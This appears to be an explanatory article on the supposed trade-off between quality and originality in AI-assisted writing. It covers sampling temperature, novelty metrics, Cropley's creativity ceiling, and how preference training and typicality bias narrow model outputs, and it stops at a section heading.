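# The trade-off between quality and originality in AI-assisted writing

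## What the trade-off is said to be

Some researchers and critics see a trade-off between quality and originality in AI-assisted writing. They argue that as a text gets better by ordinary standards, it contains less that is new. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject in seconds, and people use them for school essays, reports, letters and fiction. Many readers find this prose easy to read but uninformative.

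In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) use the term for argumentative essays. They attribute the trade-off to the fact that an original argument is harder to keep coherent than one built on widely accepted claims and common evidence. This explanation would apply equally to people writing without AI. Most of the worry about language models rests on a different explanation, based on how a model picks its words.

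### Wording, theme and claim

Suppose a pupil writes this for the school newspaper:

> They should leave the hall clock broke. Since it stopped people have to ask each other the time and thats mostly how anyone talks to the new kids, I counted four times last week. If they fix it the new kids go back to standing by the radiators.

The pupil asks a language model to improve the paragraph, and the model returns this:

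> A broken clock may seem like a minor inconvenience, but it reminds us how much small interactions matter. When new students feel welcome, the whole school community benefits. Schools should create more opportunities for students to connect with one another.

The polished paragraph has more fluency, which is how grammatical, coherent and easy to read a text is, whatever its content. But it has lost the pupil's claim that the school should leave a clock broken because it gets people to talk to newcomers. It now claims only that schools should help students connect, which every reader of a school newspaper has heard before. A novel claim is one that its intended readers have not met before. Rewording a known claim does not make it novel, but a claim can be novel to the newspaper's readers even if some sociologist already knows the effect.

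Quality here means how good a stated judge finds a text for its purpose, on a stated scale, so which paragraph has the higher quality depends on the judge. An English teacher who marks grammar and structure will prefer the polished paragraph. A head teacher deciding whether to pay for the repair will find a reason and a small count in the rough paragraph, but nothing to act on in the polished one.

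Originality is how far a text differs from a stated comparison set, so the choice of set can change whether the text counts as original. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, separates rarity in the language at large from rarity among texts on the same topic. It also repeats an older distinction between novelty relative to everything a culture has produced and novelty relative to the earlier output of one person or system. The pupil's paragraph might be ordinary compared with all English prose, because it uses common words in common patterns, and still be the only letter the newspaper has ever received in favour of a broken clock.

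Text that is merely different is easy to produce. A string of words drawn at random from a dictionary is highly original compared with almost any set of texts. For this reason, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) cautions against treating new word sequences as a measure of creativity. Psychologists usually require a creative text to make sense in its context as well as to be new.

A text can also be original in its wording, its theme or its claim while the other two are ordinary. A columnist might write that a new pupil in a corridor is "a parcel with no address on it", which is an unusual way to make the ordinary claim that new pupils are lonely. Another might write a whole essay about hall clocks, a theme no other contributor has touched, and conclude that punctuality matters. The pupil's own claim, that schools should leave hall clocks broken because new pupils then have to ask someone the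 time, would still be original in the plainest language and on the familiar theme of making friends.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who gets a list of films from ChatGPT for an article on "the best movie of all time", then writes the article by hand. The wording is the writer's own, but the substance comes from the model. Software that detects machine-written text would not flag the article, and a measure of originality based only on wording probably wouldn't either. Inoshita and colleagues make finer distinctions in essays, scoring an argument's structure, claims and evidence separately.

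Everything so far concerns one text at a time. Collective diversity is how much the texts in a group differ from one another, and homogenization is a fall in that diversity. According to *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), essays by different people may converge in their claims, themes, examples, narrative elements or phrasing. Whether convergence is bad depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a question about the capital of France has one right answer, so any variation in the answers is error, whereas people who use a model for brainstorming or fiction want answers that differ.

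### How a language model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "When new students feel", it might assign 0.4 to "welcome", 0.2 to "safe", 0.03 to "invisible" and almost nothing to "radiators". The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

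$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Because the probabilities multiply, a few unlikely tokens make a text much less likely. If a model twice picks a token with probability 0.03 over one with probability 0.4, the resulting text is about 180 times less likely than if it had picked the likelier token both times and nothing else had changed. A sampling setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent.

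The probabilities come from training. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually a very large collection of it. It continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They typically show it examples of instructions with good responses, then apply preference training, which rewards outputs like those that human or machine judges preferred when comparing several. If the judges tend to prefer the more conventional of two equally good texts, which is called typicality bias, preference training can give the model the same bias. Typicality bias is one suspected cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers when many would be good.

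### Measuring how alike two texts are

Nobody can compare thousands of essays by eye, so researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred, that a model computes from a sentence or a longer text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Embedding similarity is a score for how alike two such lists are. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, treated as vectors with entries $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and $b_1, b_2, \dots$:

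$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Inoshita and colleagues use the score to measure originality. For each claim in an essay, they find the five most similar claims in the whole collection, average the five similarity scores and subtract the average from 1. The result is the claim's rarity, so an average similarity of 0.9 gives a rarity of 0.1. "Schools should help students connect" would have close matches in any large collection of school essays, while the claim about the clock would have few.

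Embedding similarity detects shared subject matter more reliably than agreement. "The school should repair the clock" and "The school should not repair the clock" are likely to score high, though they contradict each other. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) therefore add a stricter test. They split texts into individual claims, use embeddings only to find possible matches, and group two claims together when each implies the other. A rise or drop in embedding similarity reflects some change in content, but not necessarily a change in the claims.

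### The argument in steps

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, come close to stating the whole argument against fluent machine prose. With their version filled out from other critics, it runs as follows:

1. Language models favour probable text.
2. Probable text is fluent, and it is also familiar.
3. Writers and readers accept text because it is fluent.
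4. Fluent text therefore displaces novel claims.

Sourati and colleagues base the opening premise on the training objective. They argue that predicting the next token favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, and that it remains the main influence on a model's behaviour even after post-training. This argument is incomplete, because a model that had learned the probabilities exactly, and drew tokens in proportion to them, would produce rare phrases as often as they occur in its training text. A narrower range requires something that makes the likely options even more likely, such as a low temperature, preference training or errors in what the model has learned about rare cases.

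The link between probable and familiar is also weaker than it seems, because an unusual claim can consist almost entirely of probable words. In "schools should leave the hall clock broken", perhaps only the last word would surprise anyone, but the claim depends on it. A light edit that replaces it with a likelier word can make the sentence read better but remove its point.

Acceptance is psychological, and the argument that it happens differs between writers and readers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that checking a sentence is much more passive than producing one. When text is already on the page, he writes, "it's easy to passively let the approximate word suffice". On this view, the pupil might read the polished paragraph, recognise the clock and the new students, and accept it.

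*Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines a real paragraph of this kind. The poster, who knows the subject, asked Claude Fable 5 to introduce the problem of smuggled AI chips. Claude wrote that export controls "are only as strong as their enforcement", which the poster considers either obvious or empty. It also wrote that chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are compact, but size hardly matters because smugglers mostly relabel the goods and ship them openly. It described the enforcing agency's budget as better suited to a smaller problem, where a writer with something to tell would have given the figure. The poster admits they would have missed most of these faults in a field they knew less well. This is one critic looking for faults in one paragraph, but it shows how a text can be fluent and roughly accurate and still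 offer an informed reader nothing.

However, readers do not always accept fluent text. In *LLM Voice*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) reports that the desire to read on fades, sometimes to the point of revulsion, once a post begins to sound like a model. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the editor Justis Mills (2026) reports stopping sooner at such signs than at typos, partly because clear prose no longer shows that anybody has thought the matter through. If most readers reacted this way, fluent machine text would drive its audience away before it could displace anything. A commenter on Mills's essay objected that people who dislike machine prose know only about the cases they recognise, and assume that any good machine prose they read is human. Only blind tests can settle how common each reaction is.

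The conclusion also assumes that there was a novel claim to displace, a premise critics tend to leave out. If the pupil had begun with "schools should be friendlier", polishing would not have displaced anything original. In *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, a reply to Mills written jointly with Claude, Stafiniak (2026) grants that the failures Mills describes happen but argues that a form of the practice is worth defending. A writer might, for instance, supply every idea and let the model help only with the wording. The critics' argument does not rule this out. It would work whenever the writer can tell that a claim has changed, but Schwitzgebel's point about passive checking is a reason to doubt that writers always can.

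### Four theses

People who speak of a trade-off may mean any of four things: a correlation across texts, a frontier within one model, an effect of assistance on a writer, or displacement in a body of writing or in readers' attention. Each requires different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The correlation thesis holds that, in a collection of finished texts, those with higher quality scores tend to have lower originality scores. To test it, researchers need to score each text for quality and originality using measures that don't overlap. A grader who marks down unfamiliar claims as weak reasoning will create a negative correlation, and so will an originality score based on rarity that is high for muddled sentences.

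Mixing different kinds of text can also create a negative correlation between quality and originality. Suppose 100 letters by pupils average 5 for quality and 4 for rarity, while 100 letters by a model average 9 and 1. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Across all 200 letters, the correlation is still about −0.74. It reflects the difference between the pupils and the model, and doesn't mean that a pupil who wrote a better letter would write a less original one. This concern applies directly to Inoshita and colleagues' collection, which combines student and machine essays. Selection can have a similar effect. If an editor prints letters that are either well written or surprising, letters that are neither drop out, and quality and originality will seem to conflict among those printed. Good evidence for the correlation thesis would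 therefore come from unfiltered texts of one kind on one topic.

A frontier is a limit on what one system can do. The quality-originality frontier is the highest quality a given system can reach at each level of originality, and the thesis is that this limit slopes downward: past some point, more originality costs quality. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, set out a way to study it. They define originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that do not occur in the model's training data, score quality separately for each task, and combine the two, both on a scale from 0 to 1, by their harmonic mean:

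$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2 \times \text{originality} \times \text{quality}}{\text{originality} + \text{quality}}$$

The harmonic mean of quality and originality is low when either one is low. An output with quality 0.9 and originality 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. To trace a frontier, an experimenter holds the model and the tasks fixed, varies the temperature and the prompts, and records the best quality at each level of originality. A downward slope under one method is not enough to establish a trade-off, since another method might do better on both measures. An output below the frontier can be improved in quality and originality together. Finding a frontier for word sequences does not show whether one exists for claims.

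The limits of what a model can do may matter little to someone who uses it to fix commas. The thesis about assistance is that writing with a model's help causes a person to produce a better but less original text than they would have produced alone. Nobody can observe both versions under identical conditions, so researchers usually assign writers at random to do the same task with or without help, then have judges who do not know the assignment score the results. Comparing people who chose to use a model with people who did not would confuse the effect of the tool with differences between the people. For rewriting, researchers can also compare each draft with its revision, claim by claim, as with the pupil's two paragraphs.

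Such an experiment should report originality and collective diversity separately, because they can move in opposite directions. If three pupils with little to say each ask the same model for an idea, and all receive the one about the clock, their letters become more original compared with last year's but nearly identical to each other.

Displacement concerns what a body of writing contains, or what its readers come across. The researcher Andrew Peterson's term for an extreme form of it is knowledge collapse, which *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. To show displacement in a body of writing, researchers would have to follow the claims in it over several years and estimate which of them would have appeared without language models. They would also need a way to count claims that allows for how common each one is.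 Wright and colleagues use a measure from ecology, Hill-Shannon diversity, which is computed from the share $p_i$ of each distinct claim:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and the other three make up 10 percent each, the diversity falls to about 2.6, although all four are still present.

That last possibility is why readers' attention needs separate evidence. Suppose the newspaper used to print 100 letters a year, ten of them with a novel claim, and now prints those same letters along with 900 fluent ones that have none. All ten novel claims are still printed, but someone who reads twenty letters at random now meets 0.2 of them on average, down from two. Real readers follow recommendations, search results and names they trust, which may make the novel letters easier to find or even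 harder. *Narrowing the Horizon* adds that the knowledge people can reach most easily also influences which issues they consider important. Counting what writers publish cannot detect these effects, so a test of displacement in attention would have to record what people read.

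## Why probable text is both readable and familiar

Writers on education often use the phrase "a sense of belonging". A language model trained on their work therefore gives "belonging" a high probability after "a sense of". Readers have also seen the phrase many times, so they understand it easily but learn little from it. The same repetition makes the phrase probable, readable and unoriginal.

Stock phrases are both fluent and familiar. It is harder to tell whether a model can write less familiar text without writing worse text. Researchers have studied this mainly by changing how a model samples its words and by comparing models before and after post-training.

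### Temperature

Before the software draws a token, it can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a sentence has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46. At a temperature of 2, it takes square roots instead of squaring.

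| Temperature | Likeliest | Middle | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary has almost the same chance. The ranking of tokens never changes, because temperature only stretches or shrinks the gaps between their scores.

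The same temperature also applies to every word. A setting high enough for the model to often choose "broken" in "schools should leave the hall clock broken" also makes it more likely to choose strange words in place of "should" and "the".

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With the three continuations above, top-p sampling at 0.9 would drop the least likely one and rescale the others to 0.67 and 0.33.

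### An early measurement and its weak point

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) measured how these settings affect a text's originality. The study used three models trained on Wikipedia articles and four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 trained on web pages. Each model continued 1,000 openings. The researchers then checked whether the word sequences in each continuation appeared in the model's training data, and did the same for the human text that had originally followed each opening.

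The models' text was more familiar than the human text only over short stretches. In the human Wikipedia text, 6 percent of two-word sequences and 31 percent of three-word sequences were absent from the training data, compared with 2 to 3 percent and 17 to 22 percent in the models' text. Sequences longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text. The models generally joined common short phrases into sentences that did not occur in their training data. There were rare exceptions, including passages of over 1,000 words that GPT-2 copied whole.

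McCoy and colleagues then varied the sampling. Raising k, p or the temperature made the text more original, and every change that did so also lowered its quality. But they had 336 combinations of model, prompt length and sampling method, too many for human raters, so they used perplexity as a stand-in for quality. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to some model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

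If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1 in 90, the perplexity is 90. Lower perplexity counted as higher quality.

Using perplexity to measure quality partly guarantees the result. At a higher temperature, a model more often picks tokens to which it assigns low probability. McCoy and colleagues used a different model for scoring, but it was also trained on ordinary English and would assign low probability to most of the same tokens. Perplexity would therefore rise whether the text had become worse or only more unusual. It would penalise "leave the hall clock broken" for the word on which the claim depends. It can also favour bad writing because repetitive text has low perplexity, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

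Text can, however, be more original without a matching rise in perplexity. Human Wikipedia text combined originality and low perplexity better than any of the models trained on Wikipedia did. GPT-2 came close to the human web text it was compared with, scoring a perplexity of 93.7 against 89.4 with top-p sampling at 0.95, and copying to about the same degree. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-2's training set was much larger, or because ordinary web pages are easier to match than edited encyclopedia articles.

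### Grading quality separately

Padmakumar and colleagues replaced perplexity with grades. They defined originality relative to a model's own training data, so they needed models whose developers had published that data. They chose two families, Pythia and OLMo, in sizes from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Commercial chatbots were already much more capable, but outsiders could not search their training data.

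Each model answered 250 prompts from each of three collections. In TinyStories, it continued a children's story from the opening line. In CoPoet, it wrote a single line of poetry that followed an instruction, such as to end the line with "fly". In MacGyver, it solved a practical problem using a few everyday objects. The prompts for base models began with five worked examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded every output from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to a range of 0 to 1. The grades correlated with those of human annotators at 0.53 to 0.62.

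The researchers then ran the base version of OLMo-7B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. The share of unseen word sequences rose throughout this range. The combined score, the harmonic mean of that share and the quality grade, rose at first and then fell as quality deteriorated. The best temperature varied by task.

To use invented figures, a low temperature might give quality 0.7 and originality 0.3, for a combined score of 0.42. A higher temperature might give 0.6 and 0.5, which scores 0.55, and a very high one 0.1 and 0.9, which scores 0.18. The combined score will almost always rise and then fall if originality climbs from a low start and quality eventually collapses. The experiment also showed that low temperatures sacrificed originality unnecessarily, since by this measure the model could gain originality with only a modest loss of quality before the steep decline began.

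In other experiments, sampling settings had less effect. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) kept the model, prompt and context fixed in a storytelling task and found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, varied top-p sampling in ChatGPT and found no statistically significant change in how much of its fiction overlapped with existing web text. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" did not help either.

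Padmakumar and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt, and all had small effects. For the base model, they replaced the worked examples with unusually novel ones, which slightly raised both quality and the share of unseen six-word sequences on poetry and practical problems. On poetry, quality rose from 0.394 to 0.409 and the share of unseen sequences from 0.569 to 0.614.

The post-trained version was either asked directly for novelty or given denial prompting, which lists the concepts in the model's earlier answers and forbids their reuse. Denial prompting raised the share of unseen six-word sequences in the children's stories from 0.680 to 0.730, but quality fell from 0.852 to 0.738. On the practical problems, asking for novelty lowered both novelty and quality.

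### What changes when the model changes

Sampling and prompting leave the model as it is. When Padmakumar and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo-7B with its post-trained version, both at a temperature of 1, quality and originality rose together on all three tasks:

| Task | Quality, base | Quality, post-trained | Unseen five-word sequences, base | Unseen five-word sequences, post-trained |
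|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Practical problems | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.520 | 0.559 |

The poetry result is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between quality and originality. In the terms of the frontier thesis, one model might well have a downward-sloping frontier, where gaining quality means losing originality and vice versa, while a different model has a frontier further out and does better on both.

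The size of the gain warrants caution because it comes from one pair of small models that are now old. The grading scheme for poetry also awarded points for following the instruction, containing the required words and being grammatical, but none for striking images, so a model could raise its score considerably by learning to follow instructions.

The comparison with human poetry is also weaker than it looks. The post-trained model nearly matched the human lines' quality score of 0.626 and had about twice their share of unseen five-word sequences. But the human lines came from poetry websites and Reddit, so some may have been in the training data and counted as unoriginal for that reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories in TinyStories, so those stories don't provide a human baseline.

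Later in 2025 the same researchers revised the paper as *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adding more models and better quality judgements. They still find that post-training raises the combined score, but they now attribute the improvement to quality. Originality rose with a better base model, as OLMo-2 7B produced more unseen sequences than OLMo 7B, which is the same size. The conference version adds a 32-billion-parameter model to the size comparison and again finds that larger models score higher because of their quality. The large rise in originality on poetry may therefore be specific to one model and one task. Newer training methods try to raise both quality and originality.

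Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect of post-training on originality. Their measure, the Creativity Index, is based on how much of a text someone could assemble from passages already on the web. For a minimum length $L$, they find the share of words in a text $x$ that do not belong to any matching passage of $L$ words or more, which they call $\text{uniq}(x, L)$. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

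$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(x, n)$$

Suppose a ten-word sentence contains a seven-word passage found on the web and no other match. At minimum match lengths of five, six and seven words, only the other three words count as unique, so the share of unique words is 0.3 each time. At eight, nine and ten, nothing matches and the share is 1. The index is the sum of these six shares, 3.9, while a sentence with no matches would score 6.

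Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and OLMo with their preference-trained versions, using continuations of novels. The index fell by an average of 30.1 percent after preference training, but by only 8.9 percent when they also counted close paraphrases as matches. Preference training seems to have made these models' wording more conventional, with much less effect on their content. Typicality bias in the judges could produce such a shift.

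Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the comparison corpora. Lu and colleagues checked every model against RedPajama, a collection of 900 million English web documents. Padmakumar and colleagues checked each model against its own training data, including post-training examples. A phrase that is common on the web but missing from a model's training data would count as copied in Lu and colleagues' study and original in the other.

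The choice of corpus sometimes matters. GPT-4's training data included newer and private text that RedPajama lacks, so measuring it against RedPajama would have inflated its index. Lu and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's output with text from other recent models, and human novelists scored 30.3 percent higher than GPT-4 on that basis.

I doubt that the corpus explains the whole disagreement over OLMo, though, since its training data also consists largely of web text.

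The tasks also differed, since a base model's training prepares it to continue a novel but not to write a line of poetry on request. Scoring the same outputs against both corpora would separate these explanations.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) fits Lu and colleagues' result better. It tests how well models choose words that are both unusual and appropriate to a context. Smaller model families often did best, while more advanced ones chose more appropriate but less novel words. The researchers suspect that training moves models along a frontier, which would mean that their word choices become less novel as they become more appropriate. The test covers only single words, so it may not predict how a model writes a paragraph.

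These measures also don't directly test whether a claim is new. "Friendship assists incoming pupils considerably" may be an unseen sequence, but it makes a claim that everyone knows. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, expert writers judged expressions from human and machine texts, and about 91 percent of those in the top quarter for unseen word sequences did not seem creative to them. In the open models studied, expressions with more unseen sequences also tended to fit their context less well. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* instead searches a model's whole training corpus for passages with similar meaning, which would identify the friendship claim as familiar.

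### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argues that no language model of the current kind can escape the trade-off. His paper appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025, and the University of South Australia (2025) announced it as proof of a built-in mathematical ceiling on creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the argument. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. He takes a word's effectiveness to rise with its probability, and its novelty to fall by the same amount. If $p$ is the probability, this gives

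$$C = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{4} - \left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term cannot be negative, so $C$ has a maximum of 0.25, at $p = 0.5$. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.09, and "wrench" with a probability of 0.001 would score about 0.001. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional creativity, and concludes that language models cannot reach expert standards under current design principles.

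The algebra is correct, but the conclusion also requires effectiveness to equal probability, and it often doesn't. If someone asks for a random US state, an ideal model gives each of the fifty states a probability of 0.02. Every answer is perfectly effective, but the formula gives each an effectiveness of 0.02. A word may have a low probability because it is bad, or only because there are many other good words.

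Longer texts make the problem worse. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003, so even a very predictable paragraph would count as almost completely ineffective. Scoring one token at a time avoids this, but a word's effectiveness can depend on what comes later. "The cat sat on the wrench" works well if the next sentence is about a plumber looking for the wrench.

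The formula also doesn't justify ranking people above machines. A model can compute the probability of each word in a sentence by Hemingway, and $p(1-p)$ will not exceed 0.25 for those words either. Cropley ranks people higher only by placing them on a psychological scale that does not use the formula.

Even the figure of 0.25 depends on a linear relation between novelty and probability, which Dolan lists among the limitations. If novelty were $1-p^2$, the maximum would be about 0.38. When researchers measure the two qualities separately, the scores need not add up to 1. The post-trained OLMo-7B scored 0.617 and 0.705 on poetry, which gives a sum of 1.32 and a product of 0.43. Those scales differ from Cropley's, so the scores do not contradict his maximum, but they show that a gain in one quality need not reduce the other.

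### Good words far down the ranking

A weaker version of Cropley's premise, that more likely words are usually better, could still be true. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of their study of 14 language models, *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They gave a model a partly written text, forced it to use a particular next token, and let it complete the text with its most likely words. Another model then judged whether the result was valid, meaning grammatical and sensible. They repeated this with tokens from throughout the model's probability ranking to see where the ones that led to valid text ranked.

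Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, which the researchers examined as far as rank 80,000 in one story. The proportion of valid tokens dropped sharply near the top, but more valid ones kept turning up much further down. Any method that keeps only the top of the ranking must therefore lose valid tokens or admit invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better in this respect.

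The second problem they identify is that a few tokens have most of the probability, while an enormous number of bad ones have a tiny amount each. Suppose that one good token has a probability of 0.9, nine other good tokens have 0.005 each, and 5,500 bad tokens have 0.00001 each. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine rarer good tokens rise from 4.5 percent of the total to 7 percent. The bad tokens rise from 5.5 percent to 68 percent, so a writer who turns up the temperature to get fresh ideas would mostly get nonsense.

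The losses also build up as a text gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for an idealised model that ranks all the good tokens first and whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If almost every output has to be valid, each point with more than one good continuation cuts the share of valid texts that the model effectively uses by roughly half or more. After ten such points, the share is at most about one in a thousand. Unlike Cropley's ceiling, this limit concerns the variety of a model's outputs, not how good or original any one of them can be.

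A model that rarely produces good but less likely continuations will also rarely produce any novel claims among them. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, although naming a wider range of cities would not in itself produce a novel claim.

To estimate how much the ranking problem reduces diversity, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two tokens of each output to ones already judged valid, then let the model continue normally. Diversity, measured by embeddings, was 0.40. The best ordinary method, top-k sampling tuned to keep at least 80 percent of outputs valid, scored 0.33. The scores varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The restriction is impractical for everyday writing because a judge must assess a completed text for every candidate token.

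## How preference training narrows what a model writes

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story." The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent of the stories and the name Elias in 27 percent. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88 percent.

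Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give similar responses when people make the same request many times. It can happen without any loss of quality in a single response. A story about Elias the lighthouse keeper may be good, and a reader would notice the repetition only by seeing other responses to the same request. Base models show less mode collapse than the assistants built from them, so most explanations concern post-training.

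### Typicality bias as an equation

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this narrowing to the people who judge responses. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them often, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Judges with these habits would favor familiar-sounding text, a preference called typicality bias, and preference training would pass that bias on to the model.

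Preference training gives each response a score, called a reward, that stands for the judges' preferences. For a given prompt, Zhang and colleagues split the reward for a response $y$ into two parts:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $u(y)$ is how useful the response really is, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives to the whole response, which serves as a measure of typicality. The strength of the bias is $\alpha$, which is zero for judges who care only about usefulness.

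Maximising the reward alone could push a model into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, training then looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best $\pi$, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. This requires the expression in square brackets to have the same value for every response. Calling that value $c$ and solving for $\pi$ gives $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y)-c)/\beta}$. Since $c$ is the same for all responses, it only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

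The last step is to put the biased reward into this result. The typicality part becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{u(y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\gamma$ stands for the exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$, any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. The factor $e^{u(y)/\beta}$ is the same for all equally useful responses, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base probability raised to the power $\gamma$.

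Suppose a pupil wants an opening for the letter about the hall clock, and the base model has three equally good ones with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This is the same calculation as for a temperature of one third, but applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. If $\gamma$ were 10, the most common opening would have a probability of more than 99 percent.

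Despite the bias, a rare response can still be the most likely one in this model if it is sufficiently better. With $\gamma$ at 3, the rarest opening becomes as likely as the most common one if its usefulness is higher by about $2.75\beta$. The equation therefore predicts a loss of variety where many responses are about equally good, as with jokes, stories and openings of letters, but not a general conflict between quality and originality.

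### Looking for the bias in ratings

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, helpfulness ratings rose with the probability that a base model gave to the text. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

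However, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or more complete, and clear prose may also be more probable, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing. Correctness also matters more for factual questions than for fiction, where, according to the theory, the bias has most of its effect.

The estimates cannot go directly into the formula for $\gamma$ either, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the sum over all tokens in the response. In a response of 200 tokens, the sum is 200 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, for the sum.

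If $\beta$ were 0.1, using 0.57 directly would give a $\gamma$ of 6.7 and a drastic collapse, while the corrected value gives a $\gamma$ of 1.03, which would barely change the probabilities of the three openings. The bias could still matter for long responses, because their probabilities can differ enormously. If one 200-token response had an average log-probability per token 0.1 higher than another's, the bias would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.8. These figures are not estimates for a real model, because $\beta$ varies and a training reward need not use the same scale as HelpSteer's ratings. The test is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing this causes.

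### Narrowing without biased judges

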